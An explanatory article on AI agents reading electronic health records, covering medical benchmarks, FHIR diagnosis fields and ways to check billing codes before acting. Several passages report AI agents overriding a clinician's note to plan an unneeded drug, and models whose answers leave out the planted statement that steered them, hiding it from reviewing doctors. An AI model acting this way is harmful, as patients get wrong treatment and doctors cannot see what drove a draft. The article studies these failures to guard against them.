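Insurers use software to decide who pays for a treatment. An agent that works in the patient's record often starts from the same codes, but it can change the treatment itself.

### What agents can do and where a person signs

Record systems from Epic, Oracle Health and other large vendors support FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard that lets outside software read and write to a patient's record. *PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) uses this standard to build a test version of a hospital's record system and gives language models 14 tools for working in it. Nine search the record for the patient's details, conditions, laboratory results, vital signs, social history, drug orders, procedures, clinical notes, and earlier orders for tests and referrals. Four write to the record to prescribe a drug, order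 a test or referral, book an appointment, or send a message. The last one saves a file.

A condition reaches the agent as a code and its standard name, such as "I10 Essential hypertension". The search tool's main filters are status, category, code and date of onset. None of them separates a diagnosis that a test confirmed from one that a coder took from the word "probable". The clinical notes may show which kind it is, but the agent has to decide to search them.

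In the test, an agent's prescription goes straight into the record. Among products already in use, doctors sign the notes that AI scribes draft, and clinicians make the decisions to refuse requests in Medicare's WISeR pilot. ChatGPT, however, may take "low-risk actions" on its own.

A doctor's signature protects the patient only if the doctor can see what the draft is based on. A doctor in a clinic may take longer than Cigna's reviewers did, but a drafted prescription with the reason "pulmonary embolism, not on treatment" looks like it reports a clinical finding. The doctor has to open the chart to learn that the diagnosis came from a billing code.

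### A blood thinner for a clot that was never there

In an invented case, a 58-year-old man comes to a hospital on a Friday with shortness of breath and sharp chest pain. His doctors suspect a pulmonary embolism, a blood clot lodged in the arteries of the lung. The scan that would show it requires an injected dye, which his kidneys are too weak to handle that day. The doctors admit him, start a blood thinner, and send him home on Sunday with an appointment for the scan and "probable pulmonary embolism" in the discharge summary. Hospital coders have to record a probable diagnosis as if it were certain, so the bill lists I26.99, a code for pulmonary embolism.

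By Thursday the patient's kidneys have recovered, and the scan shows clear arteries. His doctor stops the drug and explains why in a note. The bill was correct under the rules, so nobody changes it, and the billing code stays among his past diagnoses.

Seven months later the man books a visit at a new clinic about a sore knee. The night before, an agent prepares the charts, with instructions to look for conditions that lack their usual treatment. It finds a pulmonary embolism in his history but no blood thinner on his drug list, so it drafts a prescription for one. If the doctor signs it and also recommends ibuprofen for the knee, the man leaves with a blood thinner he doesn't need and a painkiller that, taken with it, makes serious bleeding more likely.

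| Step | Fact that would stop it | Where the fact is |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital bills a pulmonary embolism | None yet, because the rule requires the code | Nowhere until Thursday |
| The record keeps the code as a past diagnosis | The scan showed no clot | The radiology report |
| The agent treats the code as a confirmed clot | The doctors had written "probable" | The discharge summary |
| The agent treats the missing drug as a lapse | A doctor stopped the drug on purpose | The stopped order and the doctor's note |
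| The agent drafts a new course after seven months | Many patients finish treatment for a clot within three to six months | Treatment guidelines and the date of the code |
| The doctor signs | The man knows that he had no clot | The man himself |

An agent can miss the stopped order even when it checks the patient's drugs. Searching only for active orders is a natural way to find out what a patient takes now, but it won't return the stopped one. Claude Opus 4.6 searched this way in a PhysicianBench run.

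As with the untreated atrial fibrillation in the Medicare Advantage example, the missing drug should have made the agent doubt the code, but here the size of the doubt depends on how much time has passed. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 80% of patients with such a code really had a clot, which is odds of 4 to 1. In the first three months perhaps 10% of them are off blood thinners, compared with 95% of the patients whose scan ruled the clot out. The odds that an untreated patient had a clot are then

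4 × 0.10 / 0.95 = 0.42,

which is a probability of 30%. After a year, perhaps 60% of the patients with real clots are off the drug, and the same calculation gives odds of about 2.5, or 72%. But most of those patients stopped because their treatment was complete. Early on, then, a missing blood thinner suggests a wrong code, and later it suggests a finished course. Neither is a reason to prescribe.

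Ignoring the code would also be a mistake, because some patients with a real clot accidentally go without their drug. The agent could look for scans from the weeks after the hospital stay, or suggest that the doctor ask the man what happened.

If the doctor does sign, the false diagnosis becomes harder to find, because the man now has both a code and a matching prescription.

### Questions that the record cannot answer

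In the invented case, every entry the agent read was in the record, but the conclusion it drew was wrong. *EHR-RobustGym* (Qiao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests how often agents make this kind of mistake. It uses 5,486 pairs of questions about MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from 365,000 patients at a Boston hospital. One question in each pair has an answer in the database. The other differs in a single condition that the records don't meet, so the agent should give no answer and show what is missing.

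In one example, a user asks an agent for the first insulin dose after a patient's blood potassium first rose above 6.0. The record shows a dose at 9:00 and the high potassium result at 10:00, with no insulin after that. No dose matches the request, so an agent that reports the 9:00 dose is wrong, even though that dose is in the record.

The agents wrote their own database queries, could correct them after an error, and did not know which kind of question they had. Qiao and colleagues held back 1,008 pairs for testing. For the seven models they ran through outside services, the average success rate fell from 62.2% on answerable questions to 37.9% on unsupported ones.

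| Model | All questions: answerable | All questions: unsupported | Diagnoses and procedures: answerable | Diagnoses and procedures: unsupported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.4% | 58.4% | 84.1% | 64.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 82.4% | 37.1% | 81.4% | 49.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 78.3% | 55.8% | 71.4% | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 74.6% | 53.5% | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62.5% | 26.3% | 63.2% | 42.7% |
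| GPT-4.1 | 37.7% | 28.5% | 53.6% | 37.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 16.7% | 5.6% | 38.2% | 10.9% |
| Average | 62.2% | 37.9% | 66.4% | 48.2% |

Kimi and Gemini did almost equally well on the answerable questions but differed by 21 points on the unsupported ones, so a hospital that tested agents only on answerable questions would miss this difference. The average drop was 18 points for diagnoses and procedures, compared with 24 overall, and DeepSeek's model had no drop in those categories.

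An agent can't pass just by refusing to answer. GPT-4.1 gave no answer to 80.6% of the unsupported questions, but its searches showed why no answer was possible in only about a third of those cases. The rest counted as failures.

All seven models did worst when every record existed but the records did not fit together, as with the insulin. GPT-5.4 got 43.2% of these questions right, compared with 65.8% when a value was missing or contradicted the question. The drafted blood thinner is this type of mistake, because the code and the drug list both exist but the lapse in treatment that would connect them never happened. Tool errors explain little of the difficulty, since GPT-5.4 failed 42.4% of the unsupported questions without a single one, about twice its rate on the answerable questions.

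Telling the models to check their evidence changed their success rate on unsupported questions by only −0.5 to +6.1 points across models. Training helped much more. Qwen3-14B, a small open model, rose from 5.9% to 62.6% on unsupported questions after training on the benchmark's training questions, and it also improved on answerable ones. Developers can therefore teach an agent to notice when a record doesn't support a request.

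That skill would not have helped the man with the false clot. Qiao and colleagues changed the questions but not the data, and they got the correct answers by querying the database. If a user asked for the man's diagnoses during his hospital stay, an agent that answered "pulmonary embolism" would score a point. The benchmark also renames the table of each stay's billing codes from "diagnoses_icd" to "admissiondiagnoses". An agent could easily mistake these codes for the diagnoses doctors made when the patient arrived, although coders assign them after the patient has left.

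### Misleading evidence and bare assertions

Other researchers have planted false information and measured how much it affects a model. In *Do LLMs Value the Right Evidence?*, Feng, Lu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,050 published case reports, one finding at a time. After each finding, the model could wait for more or commit to one of ten diagnoses.

In 318 of the cases, the researchers added a finding that pointed to a particular wrong diagnosis. They wrote a weak and a strong version of the finding and inserted each at the same place in the case. In the most affected model, accuracy was 26.7 points lower with the strong version than with the weak one. This drop is not measured against the unaltered case, so the full effect of misleading evidence could be larger.

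The planted finding still raised the probability that models gave the wrong diagnosis after all the genuine evidence had arrived. The strong version also did damage when the researchers added it after the model had enough evidence to identify the disease. A scan that rules out a clot may therefore not fully cancel the effect of a code that names one.

When Feng and colleagues put the same findings in a different order, between 29.0% and 52.9% of the outcomes changed, depending on the model. An agent reading a record sees entries in whatever order it happens to search for them. Models also tended to commit to an answer too early. When the researchers made models wait for sufficient evidence in the cases where they had done so, accuracy in those cases rose by 29.6 to 48.4 percentage points. Longer reasoning made early commitment worse, as seven models in their "thinking" mode committed too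 early in at least 94% of cases.

Feng and colleagues then built a safeguard that gives the model reference notes on how to tell similar diseases apart. A separate call to the model reviews each proposed diagnosis and quotes the findings that support it, and software checks that the quotes appear word for word in the case. The safeguard raised the accuracy of five models by 12.0 to 51.1 points. But the quotation check would not catch a false code, because "pulmonary embolism" appears word for word in the man's record.

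A planted finding offers a reason for a conclusion, but a code gives only the conclusion, so it is more like a bare assertion. Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026) compared planted findings with bare assertions in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*. They added one sentence to each of 8,627 multiple-choice questions, either an invented clinical fact in favor of a wrong option or a plain statement that the wrong option was correct. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 21% of the time after the invented fact and 49% of the time after the plain statement. The corresponding rates for the other two models in the study were 43% and 62% for one and 63% and 73% for the other.

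The plain statement raised the rate at which GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option by 71 points when it seemed to come from an authority, by 53 points when its source was neutral, and by only 4 points when it seemed to come from the patient. A hospital's diagnosis code probably looks more like an authority's statement than a patient's remark. If so, an agent might give the code more weight than the man's own report that he never had a clot.

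Linzmayer and Elhadad also checked whether the models mentioned the planted sentence. When it was a plain statement, 73% to 93% of the written responses left it out, compared with 10% to 54% when it was an invented fact. This makes a doctor's approval a weaker safeguard, because a doctor reading the response may find a plausible case for the drug and no sign that a code prompted it.

A model's reasoning trace, the working text it writes before responding, mentioned the sentence far more often. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a smaller model look for steered decisions, with the threshold set to give false alarms on 5% of ordinary cases. It caught 78% of them by reading the traces of gpt-oss-120b, an open model, and at most 32% by reading any model's responses. The 78% is probably too high, because the researchers wrote the smaller model's instructions using the same data. Companies that sell the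 leading models withhold the full traces, so a hospital using one of those models can usually check only the response.

Neither study closely resembles clinical work. Case reports tend to describe unusual diseases, and the multiple-choice questions always put the false sentence in the same prominent place. A false code in a real record sits among hundreds of other entries, so the agent could miss the code or the evidence against it.

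### Holding on to an early explanation

An agent that follows a patient for days has to drop its first guesses as results come in. *RealICU* (Shen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 94 intensive care stays, also from MIMIC-IV. At 930 points in these stays, the agent saw only what had happened so far and had to judge whether the patient was improving, name the urgent problems and recommend actions. Senior physicians had read each stay to the end and noted what would have been right at each point and which actions would have been dangerous.

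Shen and colleagues also built their own agent, ICU-Evo, which keeps a running memory of each patient, including about six hypotheses on what is driving the illness. One patient had Eisenmenger's syndrome, in which a heart defect lets blood bypass the lungs, so an oxygen level of 85% to 93% was normal for them. The agent had noted early on that the patient's low oxygen did not respond to treatment. During one half hour on the fourth day, the physicians considered the patient stable, and the record showed only some water and a weight measurement. The agent still recommended oxygen to hold the level at 88% to 92%. The physicians would have given it only if the level fell below 85% or symptoms appeared.

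The researchers call this anchoring. Their evidence that the stored hypotheses cause it is mixed. Removing the hypotheses from ICU-Evo raised its score for recommending the right actions from 52.6% to 60.1% when it ran on Qwen3-235B, but lowered the score from 67.6% to 55.5% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The individual cases are more convincing, and they suggest a particular reason to worry about codes. ICU-Evo collects evidence for and against its hypotheses and can reject one. A diagnosis code on an old bill has the same influence as an early hypothesis, but later results don't remove it.

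Shen and colleagues report that up to 47.3% of an agent's recommendations were potentially harmful. That figure, for ICU-Evo running on GPT-5.4, is inconsistent with their other results. In the five largest disease groups, which contain about four-fifths of the patients, the same agent's rate was between 10% and 18%. Even if every recommendation for the remaining patients had been potentially harmful, the overall rate could not have been much above 30%. On a larger set of cases labeled by a language model, the rate was 9.0%. The physicians rated 5.2% of the hospital staff's own actions as potentially harmful, though they judged those actions individually rather than by automatic matching.

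The types of harmful recommendation are more useful than their disputed rate. Of the 394 harmful recommendations the researchers sorted, 54 concerned blood thinners. They found that agents tended to recognize part of a syndrome and propose the whole standard treatment before ruling out reasons not to give it. The agent in the invented clinic did much the same when it saw a billing code and no matching drug on the medication list.

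### An agent that overrode the record

One published run from PhysicianBench is a reason to be wary of concluding from the results so far that agents should trust the record less. The benchmark's 100 tasks come from real questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists, and a panel of physicians reviewed each task. In this run, the agent plays a hormone specialist. The patient is a 69-year-old woman with adrenal insufficiency, meaning her adrenal glands make too little of the hormone cortisol. She has written to say she is tired and her blood pressure is unstable.

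The disease has two main forms. In the primary form, Addison's disease, the glands themselves fail, and patients often need a second drug to replace aldosterone, a hormone that controls salt. In the secondary form, the glands lack the signal to make cortisol but still make aldosterone. The woman had the secondary form, which her doctors attributed to steroid eye drops and opioids.

A patient's record had the code E27.40, which correctly identified adrenal insufficiency but didn't specify the type. The agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, found the code and looked for a more specific one without success. It then opened a note about a telephone call 18 days earlier, which recorded that she had secondary adrenal insufficiency and gave the cause. The agent called the note "very informative".

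It nevertheless concluded that she had Addison's disease, mainly because of a high result for renin, a substance that rises when the body is short of salt or aldosterone. It planned to start fludrocortisone, which replaces aldosterone. She did not need the drug, which can raise blood pressure, and hers had already reached 164. Aldosterone is usually low in Addison's disease, but her result, in the same set of laboratory values, was not.

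This woman's code was correct but coarse, and the note supplied the missing detail. The agent had read both but gave more weight to its own interpretation of one laboratory value, so a rule to distrust codes would not have helped her. The remedy for a coarse code is to read the clinicians' notes and contradict them only for a strong reason.

The same run shows how a search can miss a condition that is in the record. The agent searched her conditions for "E27.4" and got no results, although the record contained E27.40, apparently because the tool matches only complete codes. A search for "E03" also returned nothing, although she had E03.9, an underactive thyroid. The empty results did no harm because this agent had already seen the full list. An agent that started with these searches could conclude that she had neither disease, and might stop the cortisol replacement that keeps her alive.

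Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5, the two best models in the benchmark, rarely reached an outright wrong conclusion like this one. More often they came close but left out a required detail, such as a dose or a monitoring plan, or wrote down the right action without creating the order. GPT-5.5 completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt and would complete an estimated 28% three times in a row.

### Testing an agent on a false code

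None of these five studies replaced a confirmed diagnosis with a code that only a bill supports and then measured how the agents responded. Linzmayer and Elhadad list a version of this test as future work, in which agents would search records that contain real documentation errors.

PhysicianBench came closest to testing how false codes affect agents, though that was not its purpose. To protect patients' privacy, Liu and colleagues deleted some diagnoses from the records at random and inserted plausible false ones, so the agents were working with some false codes. But the researchers chose false diagnoses that had no bearing on the task and did not run the same tasks on unaltered records, so the effect of the false entries is unknown.

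Researchers could directly test whether agents treat codes as clinical facts by making four copies of each record from patients whose diagnosis a chart review has confirmed. The first copy would keep the code and the notes and results behind it, the second would keep only the code, and the third would have no trace of the disease. The fourth would add a later scan that rules the disease out. Every agent would get the same instruction, such as to find patients who lack a standard treatment. If agents drafted as many prescriptions from the code alone as from the full record, they would be treating the code as a clinical fact. Comparing prescriptions from the code-only copy with those from the copy without the disease would show how many the code causes by itself.

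The test would need current models. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were among the strongest models in these studies, but stronger models have since succeeded all three. Scores go out of date quickly. GPT-5.4, released in March 2026, completed 28% of the PhysicianBench tasks, and GPT-5.5, released a month later, completed 46%. Newer models will probably be better at recognizing that a scan report contradicts a code, but they still have to open the report, which an agent cannot do if its tools return only codes.

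Such a study would also need doctors, because all five studies scored the models' own output, and in a clinic someone may have to approve a draft before it takes effect. Researchers could show the drafts to practicing physicians under ordinary time pressure, with and without the source of the diagnosis beside the prescription, and count how many prescriptions they sign for blood thinners to treat clots that don't exist.

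## Recording where a diagnosis came from

A doctor can see the source of a diagnosis beside a drafted prescription only if the record includes it. A US insurance claim has no field for marking a diagnosis as probable. FHIR, the standard many agents use to read records, has fields for how certain the diagnosis is, who made it and which test supports it. US rules make most of those fields optional, so a diagnosis can reach an agent through FHIR with as little detail as a claim would contain.

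### The fields on a condition

HL7's FHIR standard divides a record into resources, such as a drug order or a laboratory result. A diagnosis goes into a resource called Condition. In the version that US rules build on, described in HL7's *Resource Condition*, the only thing every Condition must contain is the patient it belongs to, and even the code is optional.

The category field separates problem-list entries from visit diagnoses. The verification status records how certain the diagnosis was. The case of the seventy-year-old woman with the cloudy patch on her X-ray can illustrate its six values.

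| Verification status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unconfirmed | Too little evidence to treat the diagnosis as established | A nurse writes "pneumonia?" on arrival |
| Provisional | A working diagnosis | The discharge summary reads "probable pneumonia" |
| Differential | One of several competing diagnoses | Pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart |
| Confirmed | Enough evidence to accept the diagnosis | Tests identify the infection |
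| Refuted | Later evidence ruled the diagnosis out | A heart scan shows that the patch was fluid |
| Entered in error | The entry was never valid | A clerk opened the wrong patient's record |

Two careful doctors could disagree over "unconfirmed" and "provisional", but an agent mostly needs to know that neither means "confirmed".

"Refuted" may be the most useful value. Records seldom list diseases a patient does not have, but HL7 makes an exception when someone had reason to believe a diagnosis and later evidence showed it was wrong. If the entry were deleted instead, a program that came across the old bill would find nothing to contradict it.

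FHIR marks verification status as a field that changes the meaning of the other fields, because software that ignores it will treat a refuted diagnosis of pneumonia as if the patient had pneumonia. The standard also lets programs search by this status.

Two more fields name the recorder, who entered the diagnosis and takes responsibility for the entry, and the asserter, who states that the patient has the condition. A nurse may record what a physician asserts. The recorder and asserter must be people in this version, so if an agent concludes that a patient has anemia, neither field can name the agent. The draft of HL7's *Resource Condition* for the next major version lets a device be the asserter but not the recorder. The evidence field can list symptoms or link to any other part of the record, such as a scan report.

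In FHIR, the Claim resource holds the bill the provider sends, and ExplanationOfBenefit holds what the insurer decided and paid. Each diagnosis in these resources can include its role on the bill and whether it was present on admission, but it has no verification status. If a program records which resource it read a code from, the code can be traced to a bill. Copying the code into a Condition loses that information, much as the hospital's upload to Google Health did in 2009.

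A resource called Provenance can be attached to any other resource to record who or what produced the data, when, why and from which sources.

### One diagnosis, written twice

The man with the false clot went into the hospital on a Friday, went home on a Sunday with "probable pulmonary embolism", and had a clear scan the following Thursday. An insurer's claims feed would give his diagnosis roughly like this:

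> Hospital stay, March 6 to 8. Main diagnosis: I26.99, pulmonary embolism. Present on admission: yes. Claim paid.

A Condition with its fields filled in would read:

> Pulmonary embolism (I26.99) is a visit diagnosis from the hospital stay of March 6 to 8. The hospital physician recorded it on March 8, and the entry was last changed on March 12. Its status is refuted, based on a March 12 scan that showed clear arteries.

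An agent can infer from the claim that a hospital billed for treating an embolism and that the signs of it were there when the man arrived. It cannot tell whether a scan confirmed the clot or whether his doctors later changed their minds. It can infer from the Condition that doctors suspected a clot and ruled it out four days after he went home, so the missing blood thinner doesn't need to be corrected.

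A Condition with an outdated status would help too. If nobody changed the status after the scan and it still read "provisional" in October, an agent preparing the knee appointment would have a reason to look for test results from after March 8. A seven-month-old working diagnosis is also unusual enough to mention to the doctor.

In either case, the insurer's files would still list a pulmonary embolism, because the insurer gets a bill for the scan but not the result. An agent connected to both the clinic's records and the insurer's would find the same code twice for the same stay, marked as refuted in the clinic's records and as paid in the insurer's. Its designers have to tell it that the paid claim is not independent evidence of an embolism.

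### What US systems have to send

HL7 also publishes US Core, which sets the minimum that US systems exchange through FHIR. The table combines the *US Core Condition Encounter Diagnosis Profile*, which covers visit diagnoses, with the problem-list rules in the *US Core Implementation Guide*.

| Field | Problem-list entry | Visit diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Category and code | Required | Required |
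| Clinical status (active, resolved and so on) | Must support | Optional |
| Verification status | Must support | Optional |
| Date recorded | Must support | Must support |
| Link to the visit | Optional | Must support |
| Recorder | Needed for federal certification | Needed for federal certification |
| Asserter | Optional | Optional |
| Evidence | Optional | Optional |

"Must support" means only that the sending software has to be able to fill in the field and the receiving software has to be able to read it without failing. If a clinic never recorded a verification status, its system leaves the field out, and HL7 tells the receiver to interpret a missing field as meaning that the sender has no such data. An agent that finds no status should therefore not assume "confirmed".

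Verification status is optional for visit diagnoses, where doubt is most common. A 2022 draft of the guide asked systems to support the status for every kind of condition, but HL7 has since split the rules in two and asks for it only on problem lists. From 2027, Medicare will require a link to the visit before it pays for chart-review diagnoses, but the link shows where a diagnosis arose, not whether anyone confirmed it.

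Some narrower guides have stricter requirements. HL7's *Personal Functioning and Engagement Condition Problems and Health Concerns Profile*, for patients recovering after a hospital stay, makes the asserter a "must support" field. HL7's *US Public Health Condition Problems Health Concerns* requires the status "entered in error" when someone corrects a mistaken entry. HL7 could apply both rules to ordinary records.

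Published counts of how often clinics fill in the verification status are hard to find, and the indirect evidence isn't encouraging. *Measuring the Coverage of the HL7® FHIR® Standard in Supporting Data Acquisition* found that FHIR has a place for 71% to 92% of the data that three public health registries collect. The researchers call these rates optimistic because the calculation assumes that a site has implemented the whole standard as designed. They add that a record may have no data for a field. Medplum, which makes software for building health applications, says in its developer documentation that the verification status isn't required and that an emergency patient with abdominal pain probably won't have one. HL7 notes in its problem-list rules that users don't always record when a condition began, ended or was diagnosed.

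### Relying on the problem list

Because so little else is filled in, a designer might tell an agent to trust the category, using problem-list entries and ignoring visit diagnoses and bills. This works fairly well for the entries that are present. *Accuracy of the electronic health record's problem list in describing multimorbidity*, the study of emergency patients with heart failure, found that for each of the ten most common conditions, at least 96.7% of patients without the condition had no problem-list entry for it.

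Only 51% of the patients with depression had it on their problem lists. Of the patients whose lists did not show uncomplicated high blood pressure, two-thirds had it. High blood pressure is very common in people with heart failure, so that share would be lower in an ordinary clinic, but an agent that reads only problem lists would still miss many conditions. *A multi-site randomized trial of a clinical decision support intervention* notes that many of the rules behind clinical alerts also need an accurate, coded problem-list entry.

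*Evaluation of SNOMED CT Grouper Accuracy and Coverage* (Senior, Tsai and colleagues, 2024) describes the lists at Duke University's health system as overloaded with duplicates, conflicting entries and diagnoses that no longer hold. Filling in each condition's clinical status and end date would separate out many of these entries.

A problem list can also be built from billing data. In *Assessing the accuracy of an inter-institutional automated patient-specific health problem list* (2010), Poissant, Taylor and colleagues tested a Canadian system that compiled each patient's list from the codes on doctors' claims, the reasons given on electronic prescriptions, and drugs that treat only one disease. In FHIR, an entry on such a list would have the category "problem list" even if it began as a billing code, because the category shows only which list the entry is on now. Only a Provenance record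 would show how the entry got there.

### Labels for data that AI wrote

HL7 is writing a guide, *AI Transparency on FHIR*, for marking data that software has produced or changed. It put a draft to a vote in January 2026 and was still working through the comments in August. Under the guide, every resource that AI has influenced must carry the code AIAST ("Artificial Intelligence asserted"). The code sits in the same place on every resource, so a program can find it without a second search. It can also mark a single field, such as the conclusion of a laboratory report whose measurements came straight from a machine.

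The January draft let developers choose between the label and a full Provenance record. According to *Agents on FHIR* (2026), Health Samurai's notes from a developer meeting, John Moehrke, who co-chairs HL7's security group, argued that the label should always be required. Without it, a program would have to search for a Provenance record every time. HL7 has since made the label mandatory and added a way to state how certain an AI inference is.

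Provenance stayed optional, although it records most of what a careful reader would want to know: the model and its version, the instructions it received, the patient data it read, and anyone who checked the output. The AI label alone doesn't show whether a clinician reviewed the entry, or whether AI wrote all of it or corrected one word.

The guide defines AI broadly, as any computer logic that might affect how much people can trust the health data it handles. The definition includes software that picks out medical concepts in a clinical note, so it would cover much of the coding software that hospitals now use.

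Once agents write to the record, the label helps the next agent avoid counting the same evidence twice. In the earlier example, two organizations' anemia entries for a new mother all came from one low blood count. If each entry carries the label, an agent can tell that software helped produce all of them, so they may not be independent. If each also has a Provenance record that lists its sources, the agent can trace them all to the one blood test.

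HL7 describes two other uses. The first is filtering out data that AI influenced. A developer can do this when training a model, so that an alert does not learn the patterns of the hospital's coding software. HL7 also suggests that a program recommending drugs might use only what people have asserted, while a count of disease across a population can usually include AI-written data. The second use is a recall. If a hospital learns that one version of a tool suggested anemia too readily, it can search for every entry the tool wrote and have someone review them. The search depends on the optional Provenance records, because the label does not name the model.

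At least one team already records this. Malte Sussdorff, a German developer, told the same meeting that his system was running in two practices with about ten doctors. It turns speech into text, removes identifying details, and has a language model propose entries for the record. Once the doctor approves them, the system saves them with Provenance. He was adding a small "AI assisted" mark that a doctor can click to see the details. He said working out the changes with an AI agent took about an hour, and building them took a day.

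His system chains several models, and HL7's guide doesn't yet cover how to record such chains. His team saves the speech recognition output separately, with its own Provenance record, before passing it to the language model. Either model could drop the word "probable" from a diagnosis, and a single record for the whole chain would not show which one did.

### Extra work, defaults and lost labels

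Clinicians already complain about paperwork, and these fields add to it. The AI label takes them almost no effort, since the software can fill it in automatically. The verification status is harder, because a person has to judge it. In the earlier study of pediatric trauma patients, staff seldom marked problems as resolved, and there is little reason to expect clinicians to mark diagnoses as refuted more often without being asked. The clinic that does the work also gets little of the benefit. The man's own doctor knew that he had no clot, and a status of "refuted" would mainly have helped the knee clinic. It therefore makes sense to ask for the status only when it matters most, such as when a scan rules out a disease that the hospital has already billed for.

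Software can fill in "confirmed" for doctors by default, which may be worse than leaving the field empty. Suppose, with invented figures, that 850 of 1,000 visit diagnoses are right. Careful doctors mark 100 of the 150 false ones and 50 of the true ones as something other than "confirmed". Of the 850 diagnoses still marked "confirmed", 800 are right, or 94%. Now suppose the software fills in "confirmed" and doctors make only a tenth of those changes. Then 985 diagnoses are marked "confirmed" and 845 of them are right, or 86%, barely above the 85% of all diagnoses that are right. An agent whose designers expected 94% would act on many diagnoses that it should have checked. A hospital could detect this by counting how many diagnoses have each status. If nearly every diagnosis in an emergency department is "confirmed", the field probably reflects the software's default.

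The AI label could lose its value in a similar way. If AI scribes come to draft most notes, most new entries will carry the label, and a program that excludes them will have little left to read. Software would then need the Provenance record to distinguish a diagnosis that a doctor made and a scribe typed from one that a tool proposed. The guide also relies on each system to declare its own use of AI and has no way to detect it. A hospital suspected of inflating its bills would have a reason to read the definition narrowly.

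Labels can also be lost before they reach the reader. HL7's guide covers only FHIR, not the older HL7 formats that many hospitals still use to send documents and messages. A doctor who retypes a diagnosis into a new note drops the label, and so does a language model that condenses ten years of records into a paragraph, unless its instructions say to keep the status of each diagnosis. Even if the man's record is complete, a tool that passes on only a code and its name, as the one in PhysicianBench does, will return "I26.99" and "pulmonary embolism" and leave out "refuted".

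## Checking a code before acting on it

When a diagnosis reaches an agent without its status or source, the agent can still look for other evidence that the patient has the disease. Epidemiologists have the same problem with insurance claims, and they often require more than a single code before counting a patient as ill. They use a phenotype definition, which is a tested rule that can combine codes, laboratory results and drugs to decide who has a condition.

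### Requiring a second code

The easiest supporting evidence to get is another code. For 24 of the 30 conditions in CMS's chronic conditions database, a patient counts as having the disease after one hospital code or two outpatient codes within two years. But many of the studies behind these rules never compared them with patients' charts, as Kang, Tseng and Wei (2026) point out in *Validating ICD code case definitions for condition case ascertainment in multimorbidity measurement*.

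One study compared one billing code with two as evidence that a patient had a chronic condition. It covered 23 conditions and used the records of 780,873 adults at UCLA's health system from 2013 to 2019. For each condition, trained reviewers read the charts of 20 patients with at least one code and 20 with at least two. The table shows six of the conditions and the average for all 23.

| Condition | PPV, at least one code | PPV, at least two codes | Patients lost by requiring two |
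|---|---|---|---|
| Anemia | 90% | 100% | 32% |
| Substance use disorders | 75% | 100% | 52% |
| Hyperthyroidism | 63% | 75% | 30% |
| Osteoporosis | 75% | 75% | 28% |
| Aortic aneurysm | 79% | 68% | 28% |
| Colon polyp | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Average of all 23 | 90% | 94% | 38% |

Requiring a second code raised the PPV by four points on average and excluded more than a third of the patients. For colon polyps, it excluded nearly two-thirds and did not improve the PPV, probably because a doctor who has removed a polyp has little reason to code it again.

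Kang and colleagues did not measure the accuracy of exactly one code, but their figures allow a rough estimate. For anemia, 89,257 patients had at least one code and 60,678 had at least two. At a PPV of 90%, about 80,300 patients in the larger group had anemia, and at a PPV of 100%, all of those in the smaller group did. That leaves about 19,700 patients with anemia among the 28,579 with a single code, or 69%. Requiring two codes would exclude about 8,900 patients without anemia, but also 19,700 with it. For substance use disorders, the same calculation suggests that about 52% of patients with a single code have the condition.

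For aortic aneurysm, the calculation gives an impossible result of more than 100%. The drop in positive predictive value (PPV) from 79% to 68% reflects a difference of about two charts, so it is probably due to chance.

A second aneurysm code might still not help, because Epic makes doctors attach a diagnosis to every order and the classification has no code for a disease a doctor is only checking for. Doctors at UCLA therefore often entered the aneurysm code when they ordered the scan, and a patient sent for two scans because of one suspicion can end up with two codes. Osteoporosis codes had the same problem. Errors in the substance use codes sometimes came from a drug screen that detected amphetamine in a patient with a prescription for it, and requiring a second code seems to have removed such cases.

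The UCLA data end before AI scribes became common, so they do not show how well a second code works as a check once software copies diagnoses from visit to visit. The study's standard for confirming codes was also more lenient than most. Its reviewers accepted a clinician's documentation as confirmation, so a doctor's mistaken diagnosis could pass as correct if the notes supported it.

### Pairing the code with a result or a drug

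The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews studies that use codes to find out whether a drug works or harms people. In its July 2024 guidance, it expects researchers to validate the outcome they are studying, usually against medical records. A high positive predictive value (PPV), the share of coded cases that are real, may be enough if the codes miss few real cases. If the PPV is moderate or low, researchers may need to check every potential case.

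In further guidance finalized in March 2026, the FDA warns that a diagnosis code that appears only once may stand for a disease the doctor was ruling out. It suggests requiring either two codes within a set period or one code plus the matching treatment, such as a blood thinner for a blood clot or epinephrine for anaphylaxis (a severe allergic reaction).

The 2024 guidance illustrates the trade-off with neural tube defects, a group of birth defects of the brain and spine. A broad definition that accepts any hospital or outpatient code will include most affected infants, but also many unaffected ones. Requiring a hospital code or a code for surgical repair raises the PPV but can miss a substantial share of real cases. For rare outcomes like this, the FDA describes starting with the broad definition and then verifying the diagnosis for every infant identified.

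An agent could likewise use codes to choose which patients to check, but not which to treat. Neither document is binding or written for agents, but both advise researchers to test a definition, ideally on the data source they will use, with similar patients and recent records. A hospital that copies a published rule into its agent's instructions has not tested the rule on its own patients' records.

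Requiring a matching drug as well as a code can go wrong in two ways. The man with the false clot took a blood thinner from Friday until his scan the following Thursday, so the rule "clot code plus blood thinner" would count him as a confirmed case. A designer could fix that by requiring the drug to continue for, say, at least a month. The second problem is worse for an agent that looks for gaps in care, because the rule excludes untreated patients, who are the ones the agent is trying to find.

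A scan or laboratory result is usually a better check on a billing code than a prescription is, because a doctor may prescribe a drug because of the code, but the code cannot change a blood result. But an insurer's agent often has no such result to use. One large US claims database had results for only about 30% of laboratory tests.

### How much evidence an action needs

Whether the evidence is sufficient depends on the action. The threshold for acting on a code alone also applies when there is other evidence. With H as the harm of acting wrongly and B as the benefit of acting rightly, the probability of the condition has to be greater than

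H / (H + B).

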